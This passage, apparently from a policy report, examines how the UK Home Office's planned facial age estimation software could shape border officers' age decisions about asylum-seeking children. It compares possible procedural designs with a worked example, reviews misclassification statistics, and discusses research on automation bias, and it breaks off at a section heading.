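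The law has since changed, but not in the way Yoti wanted. Any shop or pub with an alcohol licence in England and Wales must have a policy of asking for ID from anyone who looks under 18, or under a higher age it chooses, often 25. The ID used to need a hologram or an ultraviolet mark, which in practice meant a physical document. Since 15 September 2026, sellers have also been able to accept digital proof of age from an approved provider, according to the law firm TLT's *Digital age verification now in force* (2026).

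A facial age estimate does not count as digital proof of age for alcohol sales. In August, shortly before the new rules took effect, OfDIA, the government office that oversees digital identity services, explained in *How digital verification services can be used to support alcohol purchases* (2026) that age estimation services cannot join the government's register of approved providers. Sellers therefore may not use them for alcohol sales, "even for testing purposes". The Association of Convenience Stores tells its members the same in *Digital Proof of Age for Alcohol*.

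In England and Wales, an estimate cannot replace a staff age check for alcohol sales, and on OfDIA's reading it cannot even assist with one. This makes it hard to understand why the Home Office's May 2026 guide gives the example of a website scanning a customer's face before selling age-restricted products "such as alcohol". Practice may also be looser than the official position. DB Recovery Resources' *Selling alcohol*, a short undated notice, reports that another supplier is working with police in Cumbria and Lancashire to put age estimation devices in late-night venues and off-licences.

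The seller remains responsible for an unlawful sale. A licence holder who accepts digital proof must still refuse customers who are drunk and prevent adults from buying alcohol for children. Even a perfect estimate of the customer's age would not show whether an adult was buying for a child. Because of these duties, OfDIA does not allow sellers to leave self-checkouts completely unsupervised.

When the UK government consulted on the alcohol rules, 56% of respondents wanted it to allow technologies such as facial age estimation as proof of age, according to its *Age Verification Public Consultation Government Response*. But 68% thought the technology should only assist, with a person always making the final decision if it suggested that a customer was underage. Most respondents therefore wanted the same arrangement for alcohol sales that the Home Office promises for asylum seekers.

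### How far the comparison holds

The Home Office is right that a challenge age would protect children in the same way in all these settings, but they differ in what happens after a mistake.

| Setting | Child estimated above the cut-off | Adult estimated below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Gets in with no further check | Has to prove their age in another way |
| Self-checkout, as in the trials | Buys alcohol unless staff step in | Shows ID to a member of staff |
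| Border, as planned | Officers decide, with the estimate counting against the child | Officers decide, with the estimate supporting a false claim |

Websites and shops only do a second check on people whom the software estimates to be too young. This works for them because anyone wrongly held back will usually have proof of age and a reason to show it. A 17-year-old estimated to be 26 has no reason to object and gets no second check. At the border, a child mistaken for an adult in this way most needs a second check, but the Home Office's current procedure does not automatically provide one either.

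Documents cannot fill this gap. A British 16-year-old without a passport can apply for one, but a boy who has fled Eritrea may never have had a birth certificate, and asking the Eritrean authorities for one could put his family in danger.

Complaints also reveal different mistakes in the two settings, and in neither would a low number show that the software was working well. Online, adults complain when the software keeps them out, but children who get in have no wish to report it, so a website could receive very few complaints and still be admitting many children. An asylum-seeking child whom officers treat as an adult has every reason to complain, but must first find a lawyer or a local authority willing to listen.

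The harms differ in kind as well as size. An adult whom a website turns away loses a few minutes, or gives up some privacy by uploading a passport. A child who gets into a pornography site may see something harmful. Parliament took that risk seriously enough to legislate, but the child still has the same family and school. A child whom officers wrongly class as an adult can lose a home in care and protection from detention.

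The consequences of mistaking an adult for a child differ just as much between shops and the border. The Home Office says that a retailer's margin "safeguards the retailer from making an illegal sale", though it causes young adults some inconvenience. At the border, a similar margin would mean adults living among children, so the cut-off that shops use is no guide to where the Home Office should set its own.

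The government's position also seems inconsistent. It will not let a shop use an estimate to help decide whether to sell someone alcohol, but it plans to let officers use one to help decide whether someone is a child. The Home Office can fairly reply that shops don't need to guess, because their customers can prove their age, whereas officers often have to judge from appearance whether or not they have software to help.

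That reply does not address the government's other reason for caution, the lack of agreed standards. The UK government's *Alcohol licensing* explains that in 2024 the government made any use of age estimation in alcohol sales depend on national standards it had approved. A year later, Guest and colleagues wrote that testing standards for age estimation still lagged behind those for biometric verification, and that an international standard was still in draft. If the lack of agreed standards is a reason to keep the software out of alcohol sales, it is a stronger reason for caution at the border, where an error does more harm and the person affected has no ID to show.

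## Where the officer can stand in the process

A website can decide a visitor's age from the estimate alone, without anyone looking at them. At the border, an officer will meet the claimant, and the Home Office promises that the officer will decide. That promise leaves most of the procedure open. The Home Office could keep it whether the officer decides before seeing the estimate, sees the estimate first, or may not class anyone as an adult unless the estimate is high enough.

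### What the Home Office has settled

The Home Office has decided that officers will use the software only in doubtful cases, but its public guide is unclear about whether they will judge the person's age before seeing the estimate. Officers will "test their judgement" against the estimate, which suggests that they form a judgement first, but the guide does not require them to write it down before they look. The guide also describes the estimate as information that will inform the decision, which is consistent with officers seeing it before they form any view. In *Home Office*, her written answer of 4 June, Jones (2026) similarly called the estimate "an additional source of information" for officers who would make the final decision.

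Neither the guide nor the current instructions to officers set out an order of steps, a rule for disagreements or a cut-off. In a written answer of 15 July, the Home Office said it had made no final decisions about how the tool would work in practice, "including how results will be displayed and weighted" (UK Parliament, 2026). It said trials during 2026 would inform the design, and promised to publish full guidance on how much weight officers should give the results.

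In June, 63 organisations had already asked the border security minister, Alex Norris, for these details in an open letter, reproduced in full in Human Rights Watch's *UK*. They asked at which stages officials would use the software, what decisions would follow from an estimate, and how officers would take it into account. They also asked how a claimant could examine the result, contest it and appeal against the decision, and requested a reply within 21 days. Jones had partly answered the first question two weeks before the letter, when she said the "current intention" was to use the software in initial age decisions at the border. The July answer shows that the Home Office could not yet have fully answered the question about officers.

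The department can reasonably say that it should run its trials before it writes the rules. But a trial has to use the estimate at some point in the procedure, and its results will apply only to the arrangement it tests.

### Seven possible designs

In the designs below, "the officers" are the two officers who must both judge a person to be significantly over 18 before they can class that person as an adult based on looks and manner. An estimate is "high" if it is at or above whatever cut-off the Home Office chooses, and "low" if it is below.

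**The officer records a view, then sees the estimate.** Each officer meets the claimant, decides whether the person is significantly over 18, and writes down the answer with reasons before opening the estimate. If the two conflict, the officer can keep the first view or change it, and a strict version would require a written explanation either way. This order is the most natural reading of "test their judgement". A reviewer could later see who changed their mind and in which direction. However, an officer who knows an estimate is coming may take less care over the first view.

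**The officer sees the estimate first.** A colleague photographs the claimant on arrival, and the officer starts the meeting knowing that the software estimated the claimant's age at 23. The officer then forms a single view that takes the estimate into account. The officer will rarely disagree openly with the estimate, because they have no earlier view for it to contradict. This is probably the quickest arrangement at a busy reception centre, but nobody could tell from the file what the officer would have thought without the estimate.

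**Two officers record their finding without seeing the estimate, and another official then compares the two.** In the mildest version, a mismatch goes into the statistics and has no effect on the claimant. In a stronger version, a senior officer reviews the case before anyone sends the claimant to adult accommodation. The estimate then affects the outcome only through that reviewer, and the rules the reviewer follows would matter as much as those the original officers follow.

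**The estimate determines who gets a full examination.** Officials photograph everyone whose age is in doubt. People with high estimates go before two officers for a full examination, while people with low estimates go to a local authority as children. Officers still make every adult finding, but the software determines whom they examine. No disagreement can arise over people with low estimates, because no pair of officers examines them. It would be far more dangerous for children if officers concentrated on low estimates and processed high ones quickly. In the Home Office's plan, officers select whose photographs the software will analyse, based on their doubts about a person's age.

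**The estimate replaces the second officer.** One officer finds the claimant significantly over 18 and then runs the software. A high estimate counts as the second finding, and the claimant is treated as an adult. If the estimate is low, the officer lacks that finding and has to treat the claimant as a child. This would save a senior colleague's time, and the Home Office could still say that an officer had decided. But a second person would no longer have to meet the claimant, as the process now requires.

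**The estimate can only block an adult finding.** If two officers find the claimant significantly over 18, one of them runs the software before the finding takes effect. Otherwise, they do not run it. A high estimate leaves their finding unchanged. If the estimate is low, they must treat the claimant as a child and refer the case to a local authority. This can help a child whom the officers have misjudged, but it can also help an adult who is lying.

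**The estimate can also prompt an adult finding.** A high estimate can matter even when the officers were not going to class the claimant as an adult. The rules could make it enough for an adult finding, or they could only require the officers to look again or call in a colleague, in which case the officers may still conclude that the person could be a child. Someone who may be a child might also claim to be an adult, perhaps because traffickers have told them what to say. A low estimate would give officers a reason to stop and ask more questions.

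The Home Office could combine these. For example, officers might record a view first and then be allowed to change it only in the claimant's favour.

### One thousand disputed people

An invented example shows how far the outcomes can differ. Suppose officers doubt the ages of 1,000 people who claim to be children, of whom 400 are children and 600 are adults. The two-officer procedure alone classes 10% of the children and 60% of the adults as adults. The software, at a given cut-off, classes 20% of the children and 80% of the adults as adults. Suppose also that the officers' errors and the software's errors are independent once true age is taken into account, so a child whom the officers misjudge is no more likely than any other child to get a high estimate.

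Both the officers and the software would then class 8 of the children as adults, because 10% of 20% is 2%, and 2% of 400 is 8. The same arithmetic gives the other groups:

| Officers' own view | Estimate | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | High | 8 | 288 |
| Adult | Low | 32 | 72 |
| Child | High | 72 | 192 |
| Child | Low | 288 | 48 |

Here "child" includes anyone the officers are unsure about and therefore treat as a child. The officers and the software disagree about the 368 of the 1,000 people in the two middle rows, so the outcome depends on how those cases are decided.

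| What happens on disagreement | Children classed as adults | Adults correctly classed | Share of adult findings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officers' own view stands | 40 | 360 | 10% |
| The person is an adult only if both agree | 8 | 288 | 3% |
| The person is an adult if either one is enough | 112 | 552 | 17% |
| The officers always follow the estimate | 80 | 480 | 14% |
| The officers give way half the time | 60 | 420 | 13% |

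The people assessed, the officers' unaided judgement and the software are the same in every row, and an officer could sign all 1,000 decisions in each. Yet the number of children classed as adults ranges from 8 to 112, so we can't work out that number from knowing only that "the officer decides".

Some of the designs correspond to a single row. The first row applies if an official compares the estimate afterwards and only keeps statistics. A block produces the second row, as does selection by estimate if officers judge the selected people exactly as they otherwise would. An automatic prompt with no block produces the third. But if officers see the estimate and are free to act as they like, any row could result, or something in between. Lighthouse Reports quotes Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch warning that people tend to trust a computer over their own judgement. If she is right about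 border officers, the result would move towards the fourth row without anyone changing the rules.

The outcome also depends on which estimates officers defer to. In the last row, they defer to high and low estimates equally often. As a result, they correctly class 16 children whom they would have misjudged, but class as adults 36 children whom they would have protected. If they deferred to low estimates half the time and never to high ones, they would class 24 children and 324 adults as adults. If they instead deferred to high estimates half the time and never to low ones, they would class 76 children and 456 adults as adults. An instruction to "take the estimate seriously" could lead to either result.

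More adult findings can be beneficial, since each adult whom officers miss may end up living among children. Whether they are depends on how many missed adults are as bad as one misclassified child. A block prevents 32 children from being misclassified but misses 72 more adults, or 2.25 adults for each child. An automatic prompt catches 192 more adults but misclassifies 72 more children, or about 2.7 adults for each child. Someone who thinks misclassifying one child is worse than missing three adults should therefore want the block and reject the prompt, while someone who thinks it is no worse than missing two should want the opposite. The Home Office's deliberately high threshold for adult findings suggests that it gives considerable weight to the child, but it has never quantified that weight.

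For the design in which software replaces the second officer, suppose also that the first officer alone would class 15% of the children and 70% of the adults as adults, which is 60 children and 420 adults. A second officer reduces this to the 40 children and 360 adults in the example. Software whose errors were independent of the first officer's would reduce it to 12 children and 336 adults. On these figures, the software is the better second check, because a second officer who meets the same tired teenager may make the same mistake as the first.

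But the software may make the same mistake, since a face that looks old can mislead both it and the officer. If 70% of the 60 children whom the first officer misjudged also got high estimates, 42 would be classed as adults, slightly more than with two officers. Overlapping errors would also weaken the block. If 20 of the 40 children whom the two officers misjudged got high estimates, instead of 8, a block would prevent only 20 of the 40 errors. The Home Office therefore needs to know how often officers and software are wrong about the same children, which it cannot work out from their separate error rates.

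### The fit with the current rules

The Home Office already has detailed rules for the second officer, which it did not write with software in mind. Under these rules, the second officer may not assess a claimant from a photograph, yet the department plans to consult software that estimates age from a photograph alone.

The Home Office could defend this by arguing that software trained on millions of faces gets more from a photograph than a person can. That may be true, but poor photographs affect the software too, as Cognitec's results on border pictures showed. A better defence is that the rule stops anyone from relying on a photograph alone, and officers who consult the software will also have met the claimant. This defence works for any design in which two officers still do their job, but not if the estimate replaces one of them. The Home Office would have to rewrite its instructions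 to allow that replacement.

An age estimate can make it harder for the second officer to meet two requirements: judging independently and having at least as much information as the first officer. If the first officer has seen an estimate of 24, showing it to the second gives both judgements a shared possible source of error, but withholding it leaves the second with less information. The Home Office says it wants independent decisions because people will not always agree on whether someone looks significantly over 18. Agreement between two officers who have both seen the estimate is weaker evidence than agreement between two who have not. The simplest way to meet both requirements is to keep the estimate from both officers until each has recorded a view.

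Another difficulty is that "significantly over 18" has no specific age. Officers do not apply a margin in years, so the Home Office has no number to copy if it wants the software to allow a similar margin. If it programs a cut-off of 23, it will have given the phrase a number for the first time, at least for the software, and officers may start to use that number themselves. If the software instead shows officers only an estimated age, each officer will have to decide whether 21 is high enough, and two officers may disagree about the same claimant.

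In borderline cases, officers must not rely solely on appearance and demeanour. A high facial age estimate does not supply the other evidence they need, because it is also based on the person's appearance. If officers mistake it for separate evidence, or the new guidance lets them count it as such, they could class a borderline claimant as an adult without learning anything about the person beyond how they look.

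Patel and Golahmadi raise a broader version of this objection in *Can AI determine a child's age?* They work at Simpson Millar, a law firm that advises young people in age disputes. They argue that software that estimates age from the face is hard to fit into the legal framework because the courts have long distrusted appearance as a guide to age. Their main authority is the Merton case, in which the High Court required assessors to consider a young person's history and circumstances as well as their appearance. The argument is strong against using the software in a full assessment, which the Home Office has ruled out, but weaker against using it in the initial decision, where officers already judge by appearance and demeanour. According to Jha, the UK Supreme Court upheld that policy in *BF (Eritrea)* in 2021.

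The current rules may already partly prevent officers from finding that someone is an adult when the facial age estimate supports their claim to be a child. Officers can find that someone is significantly over 18 only if there is little or no supporting evidence for the claimed age. Someone who claims to be 17 and is estimated to be 17 could argue that the estimate is supporting evidence. The Home Office has not said whether it would accept this argument.

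The department's public statements are also hard to reconcile with a block. It told Lighthouse Reports that the software "does not replace or overrule human judgement". Taken literally, that rules out an automatic prompt. It also rules out a block, the design that best protects children in the example, because a block would let a low estimate overrule two officers who believed the claimant was an adult.

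Ministers' aims also suggest that the software would do more than block adult findings. Lighthouse Reports quotes a November 2025 press release in which the Home Office promised that the technology would "root out" migrants who falsely claim to be children. A tool that can only block adult findings cannot do that, because it can only reduce the number of people classed as adults, from 400 to 296 in the example. For the software to catch adults whom officers now miss, a high estimate has to change some decisions from child to adult.

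In announcing the plan, Angela Eagle described the software as a test for staff who are unsure whether someone is over 18, or who do not accept the age the person gives. Under the current rules, an unsure officer must treat the claimant as a child. A low estimate would not change that outcome, so the software could change it only by persuading the officer that the claimant is an adult. If the officer is already confident that the claimant is an adult, only a low estimate could change the outcome. The Home Office plans to allow officers to use the software in both situations. Whether it mostly protects children or mostly identifies adults therefore depends heavily on whether officers use it mainly when they are unsure or when they are confident.

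### The tool as a gatekeeper

Most criticism of the plan concerns accuracy and bias. Jha argues that where the software is used in the asylum process is a separate problem, which better accuracy would reduce but not remove. Most of the safeguards that might correct a mistake are part of the procedure for children, so an estimate that sways the first decision also affects who gets a chance to show that it was wrong.

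In *BF (Eritrea)*, the Supreme Court held that people should deal with mistakes under the policy by challenging individual decisions, not the whole policy. That puts the burden on people who have just arrived, may not speak English and have no right of appeal. In *N.B.F. v Spain* (2018), the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child called age determination "of fundamental importance" because it decides who receives protection as a child.

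Officers already misjudge some children as adults in initial age decisions. Jha cites an inspection of 100 such decisions from 2023–24. Local authorities later assessed 29 people in the sample whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found that 22 were children. These 29 cases don't show how often adult findings are wrong overall, because people who really are children have more reason to approach a local authority. POST's figure of 17% for the second half of 2025 is a better guide, though it may miss children who never got a second assessment. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium reports that officials initially misjudged at least 326 children as adults over the same six months.

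The Home Office's reply to Lighthouse Reports says, in effect, that anyone whose age is in doubt would still be referred to local authority social workers. They would have more time and evidence to assess the person's age, and no estimate would bind them. This is a substantial protection. Patel and Golahmadi cite Home Office data showing that social workers are more than twice as likely as border officers to record young asylum seekers as children. The difference may partly arise because social workers see a different mix of cases, but a child who reaches them has a better chance of being recognised as a child than one who does not.

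The reply covers only the doubt that remains after officers have seen the estimate. In the example, officers working alone send 360 of the 400 children on as children. With a block, that rises to 392. If a high estimate is enough for an adult finding, it falls to 288, and the officers would otherwise have believed the 72 lost children or given them the benefit of the doubt. Even then, officers could truthfully report that they had referred every case they were still unsure about.

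The gatekeeping argument is therefore strongest against a tool that can make an adult finding more likely. If the software could only block adult findings, it would make sense to use it at the first decision, because a child wrongly classed as an adult at that stage has no automatic second chance. Jha's concern about timing would then be a reason to use the tool early, though more adults would still be treated as children.

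According to EIN, the Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium insists that the estimate must never be the determinative basis for an adult finding. That condition could distinguish these cases. A rule could meet it by letting officers class someone as an adult on looks and manner only if both had recorded that finding before either saw the estimate. If they took as much care over their first view as they do now, they could then class no more than 40 of the 400 children in the example as adults, however much they trusted the software. A promise that an officer will sign the decision does not meet the condition, because the estimate may still have changed the officer's mind.

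## What an estimate does to an officer's judgement

If officers record a view of someone's age before they see an estimate, the number of children they misclassify depends on how accurate that view is and whether the estimate changes it. Official figures give some idea of how well officers judge age unaided, but they are easy to misread. Most evidence on the effect of computer advice comes from experiments in other kinds of work.

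### Officers' record without the software

The Home Office's *How many people have their age assessed?*, published on 21 May 2026, has the fullest figures. The department recorded 4,320 initial age decisions between July 2025 and March 2026. Of those with an outcome, officers found 44% of people to be significantly over 18, and another 6% signed a form admitting to being an adult. Officers accepted 32% as children and treated the remaining 18% as children until their age could be looked into further.

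POST describes 43% of the people in the year to March 2026 as initially assessed as adults, but that percentage includes people first assessed by a council as well as those seen by officers. It also uses the most recently recorded date of birth, so it already includes some corrections.

The figure of 17% for adult findings that later proved wrong comes from the same release. Of the 1,885 people found to be adults at their first assessment in the second half of 2025, 949 had entered a second assessment by April 2026. Assessors had found 326 of them to be children, 377 were still waiting, and the other 246 had apparently been found to be adults again.

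The 326 children are 17% of everyone first classed as an adult, but 57% of the 572 people who had a result from a second assessment. Neither percentage is the true error rate. The 17% is calculated as if everyone who is still waiting, or who never had a second assessment, were an adult. It would rise to 37% if all 377 people still waiting proved to be children. The 57% covers only people who disputed the finding or were referred, and children are probably over-represented among them.

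These figures also give a rough share of children misclassed as adults, which is easier to compare with the software's error rates. Assessors first assessed 3,720 people in those six months, so 1,835 were not classed as adults. If all 1,835 were children, the 326 known mistakes would be 15% of all the children. Some of the 1,835 were probably adults, and some misclassed children have probably not been identified, so the real share is likely to be higher. This assumes that the second assessments were right, and social workers made a few of the first assessments. Still, 15% is higher than the 10% assumed for officers in the thousand-person example.

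Dorling, in *First-ever Home Office data reveals hundreds of child refugees wrongly treated*, reports figures that the Helen Bamber Foundation, a charity for survivors of torture and trafficking, collected from councils. In 2025, 85 councils in England and Scotland received 1,504 referrals of people who said they were children but had been sent to adult accommodation or detention. The councils decided 1,454 of these cases and found 52%, at least 755 people, to be children. The Refugee Council and two other organisations, in a report cited by Jha, counted more than 1,300 children wrongly assessed as adults between January 2022 and June 2023.

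Campaigners sometimes overstate what these numbers show. The Greater Manchester Immigration Aid Unit (GMIAU) writes that "well over half of these decisions are wrong" because social workers overturn more than 50% of them, but that rate covers only the decisions that reach social workers. Dorling describes the 377 people awaiting a second decision as children, although nobody has yet settled their ages.

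The Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examined a sample of 100 decisions. Jha counts 22 children among 29 people in the sample whom councils had assessed. Watson (2025), in *Home Office age assessment inspection*, an article for the law firm Browne Jacobson, counts 22 children among 38 people who disputed a finding that they were adults. Both counts can be right if councils had not decided the other nine cases. The inspectors said the sample was too small to be statistically significant.

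Human Trafficking Search's *94 children mistakenly sent to detention under UK-France migration scheme* gives a separate count for people detained under the "one in, one out" agreement, under which Britain returns some small-boat arrivals to France. It reports 304 age disputes between August 2025 and May 2026, 31% of which ended with the person being identified as a child.

| Period | People counted | Share found to be children |
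|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | All 1,885 people first classed as adults | 17% |
| July–December 2025 | The 572 of them with a second answer | 57% |
| 2025 | 1,454 referrals that councils decided | 52% |
| 2023–24 | 29 people in the inspection sample whom councils assessed | 76% |
| August 2025–May 2026 | 304 disputes under the agreement with France | 31% |

All of these figures depend on the later answer being the true one. It is probably more accurate, but social workers can be wrong too. A study of social workers' assessment reports, summarised by EIN, found that the social workers relied on physical appearance more than on anything else and drew no conclusion from 66% of the possible signs of age they had recorded. If the same face sometimes misleads both officers and social workers, they will make some of the same mistakes, and these figures will not count them.

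The statistics are also much weaker on adults who are accepted as children. When officers give someone the benefit of the doubt and a council later finds that the person is an adult, the Home Office does not count the first decision as overturned, because it was never a formal finding about age. Of the council assessments that produced an outcome between July 2025 and March 2026, 28% found an adult. Some had been living among children before the assessment, while others had come from adult accommodation and were confirmed as adults. The published totals do not separate the two groups, so nobody can use them to work out how often officers accept an adult as a child.

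### How officers reach their mistakes

The inspection, from July 2024 to February 2025, helps explain the figures. Inspectors watched interviews at the Home Office's Kent Intake Unit and at Western Jet Foil in Dover. EIN's *Home Office to trial AI estimation tool for assessing age* reports that they saw some sensitive questioning and well-reasoned decisions. They also saw hostile questioning, reliance on generic physical features, and interviews that dwelt on whether the claimant was believable, which should not be a factor at this stage.

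The officers were not specialists. They assessed age as one part of a wider job, and many had learned how from colleagues. Watson notes that a new course existed, but that most staff had not taken it by late 2024. Quality checks mainly covered whether the paperwork was complete. According to GMIAU, the inspectors heard officials repeat racial stereotypes, including an unfounded claim that Vietnamese people "did not show signs of ageing".

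David Bolt, the Chief Inspector, was most struck by the department's "surprising lack of curiosity" about decisions that were later overturned (Bolt, 2025, *Inspection report published*). The prevailing view was that councils assess age so differently that officers could learn nothing from the results. This makes some sense, since a social worker's finding after six weeks may depend on facts that no officer could have discovered in an hour. But officers who saw a run of these findings would still learn which kinds of face or manner they tend to misread. Without that feedback, an officer can make the same mistake for years and grow more confident.

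The Home Office (2025) accepted all eight of the inspection's recommendations. It said every officer in the Kent unit who makes these decisions had received the training, and promised to evaluate that training. It has since told Parliament that it has introduced minimum quality standards, finished the first part of the evaluation and started work on feedback mechanisms. The figures for late 2025 cover a period after the training but before some of the other changes, so they cannot show whether those changes have worked.

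### The case for a second source of information

This record is the best argument for the software. The Home Office's own statisticians write that officers make initial age decisions "at pace, often with limited or incomplete information". Two officers may apply different standards to the same teenager, and one officer's standards may change over a night shift. A program applies the same settings to everybody. It can still be biased, but anyone with enough photographs of people of known age can measure how often it misclassifies, for example, girls from West Africa. The Home Office could hardly run the same test on every officer.

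The software's developers also corrected it against a very large number of true ages, whereas an officer may see thousands of young people and rarely learn how old any of them were. In her July 2025 statement, reproduced by EIN, Angela Eagle stressed that the technology gives an estimate "with a known degree of accuracy". An estimate of 16 might be the only thing that stops two tired officers from sending a child to adult accommodation.

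Averaging an officer's guess with a program's can also be more accurate than using either alone, even when the two are equally accurate. Suppose both guess ages with no tendency to go too high or too low, and the errors of each have a standard deviation of 3 years. If their errors are independent, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 2.1 years.

Opponents have a reasonable answer to most of this. Eagle's "known degree of accuracy" comes from test photographs, and accuracy is much less well known for exhausted teenagers at Dover. The inspectors recommended other sources of information, such as social workers and interpreters, who could tell officers things they can't learn from a face. Dorling wants officers to treat someone as an adult only if they appear to be over 25, which she says was Home Office policy from 2019 to 2021. That would protect more children without any software,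 though more adults would pass as children.

The Home Office could adopt these measures alongside the software. But the statistical argument depends on the officer and the program making different mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, averaging their estimates reduces the standard deviation only from 3 years to 2.6, and if they always make the same error, it stays at 3.

### Whether the estimate is a second opinion

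A face that looks old can mislead both the officer and the software. Their agreement would then be one piece of evidence, counted twice.

In the thousand-person example, two officers working alone misclassed 40 children as adults. The table shows how many of these children would still be classed as adults if an adult finding also needed a high estimate, depending on how often the software erred on them too. As before, 80% of the 360 adults whom the officers correctly identified have high estimates.

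| Share of the 40 misjudged children who also get a high estimate | Children still classed as adults | Chance that a person whom both call an adult is a child |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 8 | 3% |
| 50% | 20 | 6% |
| 80% | 32 | 10% |
| 100% | 40 | 12% |

Before the software is used, a person whom the officers have judged to be an adult has a 10% chance of being a child. If the software's errors are independent of the officers' errors, a high estimate reduces this chance to 3%, and the officers are right to feel more certain. At an overlap of 80%, the chance stays at 10%, because misjudged children are then just as likely as real adults to get a high estimate. The officers would feel reassured even though the estimate gave them no evidence that they were right. Above 80%, a high estimate would be slight evidence that they had made a mistake.

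Whatever the overlap, requiring a high estimate lets through the same 72 adults, even at 100%, when it rescues none of the children.

Officers' and programs' errors probably overlap much more than they would if they were independent. Ganel, Sofer and Goodale (2022), in *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated in current AI technology*, compared people's guesses with those of a large sample of age estimation programs and found similar patterns of errors. For example, both overestimated the age of smiling faces, and the programs did so by more. The programs were also less accurate overall. Dorling appears to rely on this study when she writes that AI can be less accurate and more biased than people, "with similar patterns of errors".

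That study is not conclusive for border decisions. The software has improved considerably since 2022, so the finding that people were more accurate may be out of date. People and programs can also have similar average biases without misjudging the same individuals. Two assessors could both overestimate the ages of smiling people by two years on average and still disagree about most of them.

Some of the officers' mistakes have nothing to do with the face. Software that analyses only the face may correct an officer who distrusts a boy because he avoids eye contact or gives a confused account of his journey. The overlap between the officers' mistakes and the software's should therefore be largest where officers misjudged age from appearance, and smallest where they relied on manner or credibility. The inspectors found both kinds of mistake among officers.

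### How advice changes a judgement

Even a useful age estimate can make decisions worse if officers give it too much or too little weight. Psychologists describe several ways this happens.

Automation bias is the tendency to give a computer's output too much weight, or to stop checking because the output is there. Researchers found it in aviation long before modern AI, and have since found it in medicine, the military and recruitment (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). A review they cite, by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), pooled medical studies and found that wrong computer advice made a wrong decision 26% more likely than no advice did.

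People who see a number before making their own estimate tend to stay too close to it, even if they know it is unreliable. This effect is called anchoring. An officer who has read "23" may adjust downwards by only a year or two, even if the same face would have looked 18 without the number.

Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype and ignore it when it does not. For example, an official who believes that Vietnamese people look younger than they are could dismiss a low estimate for a Vietnamese boy because any Vietnamese adult might get one too, but accept a high estimate as conclusive.

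People can also trust software too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it outperformed them. A border officer who remembers one absurd estimate might ignore a later, accurate one that could have kept a child out of adult accommodation.

Following a high estimate is not in itself a sign of any of these, because a sensible officer should move some way towards it if the software is accurate and its errors are independent. The important questions are whether officers move further than the evidence justifies, and whether they move as readily towards a low estimate as a high one.

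### Experiments with computer advice

Judging identity from a face is the task closest to judging age from one. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked several hundred volunteers to rate how likely it was that two photographs showed the same person. Some first saw an earlier decision, "same" or "different", and were told it came from either a computer or another person. Seeing that decision moved their ratings by a full step on the scale.

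The volunteers still looked at the faces, and they distinguished matching from non-matching pairs as well with the labels as without them. The labels changed how much resemblance they required before calling a pair a match. They followed the computer's labels as much as the human ones, although they said they trusted people's ability less than the computer's.

As an invented example of such a change, suppose 17-year-olds look 18 to an officer on average and 22-year-olds look 22, with a standard deviation of 3 years in both groups. If the officer requires an apparent age of 22, 9% of the 17-year-olds and 50% of the 22-year-olds will be classed as adults. If a high estimate leads the officer to require only 21, those shares rise to 16% and 63%. The officer would still examine every face as carefully as before, and could honestly say so, but would accept weaker evidence that someone is an adult.

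Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, studied a setting closer to a government office. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, in which participants received a prediction about staff and made an employment decision. Participants were told that either an algorithm or human experts had produced the prediction. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the experts. The second, with 904, gave the same result, but participants followed the advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority.

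The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If that is right, officials can resist selective adherence, but it may take a national scandal to prompt them, and their alertness may fade.

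These results count against the simplest form of the critics' argument, that officials defer to a computer because it is a computer. But both studies compared advice from a machine with advice from a person, so they do not show that a machine's advice has no influence. Howard and colleagues found that people deferred to both. The second officer already has to judge independently of the first, and an estimate calls for at least the same precaution, even if it has no special authority.

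In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged whether a series of defendants were guilty, with help from what they believed was an AI system. Some saw the system's answer before giving their own judgement and others saw it afterwards. Wrong answers from the system made participants less accurate, particularly when they saw those answers before judging.

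In a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a program that discriminated by sex or one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either program, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Those who used the fair program made less biased choices, though their own prejudices still affected the result.

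This last experiment is the most worrying for the Home Office's plan, which relies on officers to notice when an estimate is wrong. Professionals doing familiar jobs rejected bad advice no more often than good advice, even though they could compare it with an applicant's qualifications or finances. The software's errors affect African children most. An officer looking at a 16-year-old girl from Eritrea without papers may have no comparable information, and would have to recognise that the estimate was too high from her face, the same evidence the software used.

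None of these experiments had border officers judge age. The participants were volunteers, members of the public, civil servants, bank staff and recruiters, most of whom dealt with invented cases that had no consequences. Officers might be more careful because a mistake can harm a child, or less careful because they are tired, have a queue waiting and will probably never hear what happened to the person. We can reasonably expect an estimate to shift officers' judgements somewhat, but we can't tell from these experiments by how much.

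Whether an estimate is high or low matters as much as by how much, as the thousand-person example showed. Inspectors described interviews in which officers seemed to be looking for signs of dishonesty. Officers who already suspect dishonesty may accept a high estimate more readily than a low one.

A visible estimate could also influence the claimant. Inspectors found that some young people had felt pressure to sign the form stating that they were adults, or had not understood it. An officer could newly try to persuade a frightened 17-year-old to sign by telling him that the software estimates his age at 24. If he signs, he is treated as an adult by his own admission, and no one needs to find him significantly over 18. The Home Office has published new guidance on these forms since the inspection, but it predates the use of the software.

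### What reduces the effect

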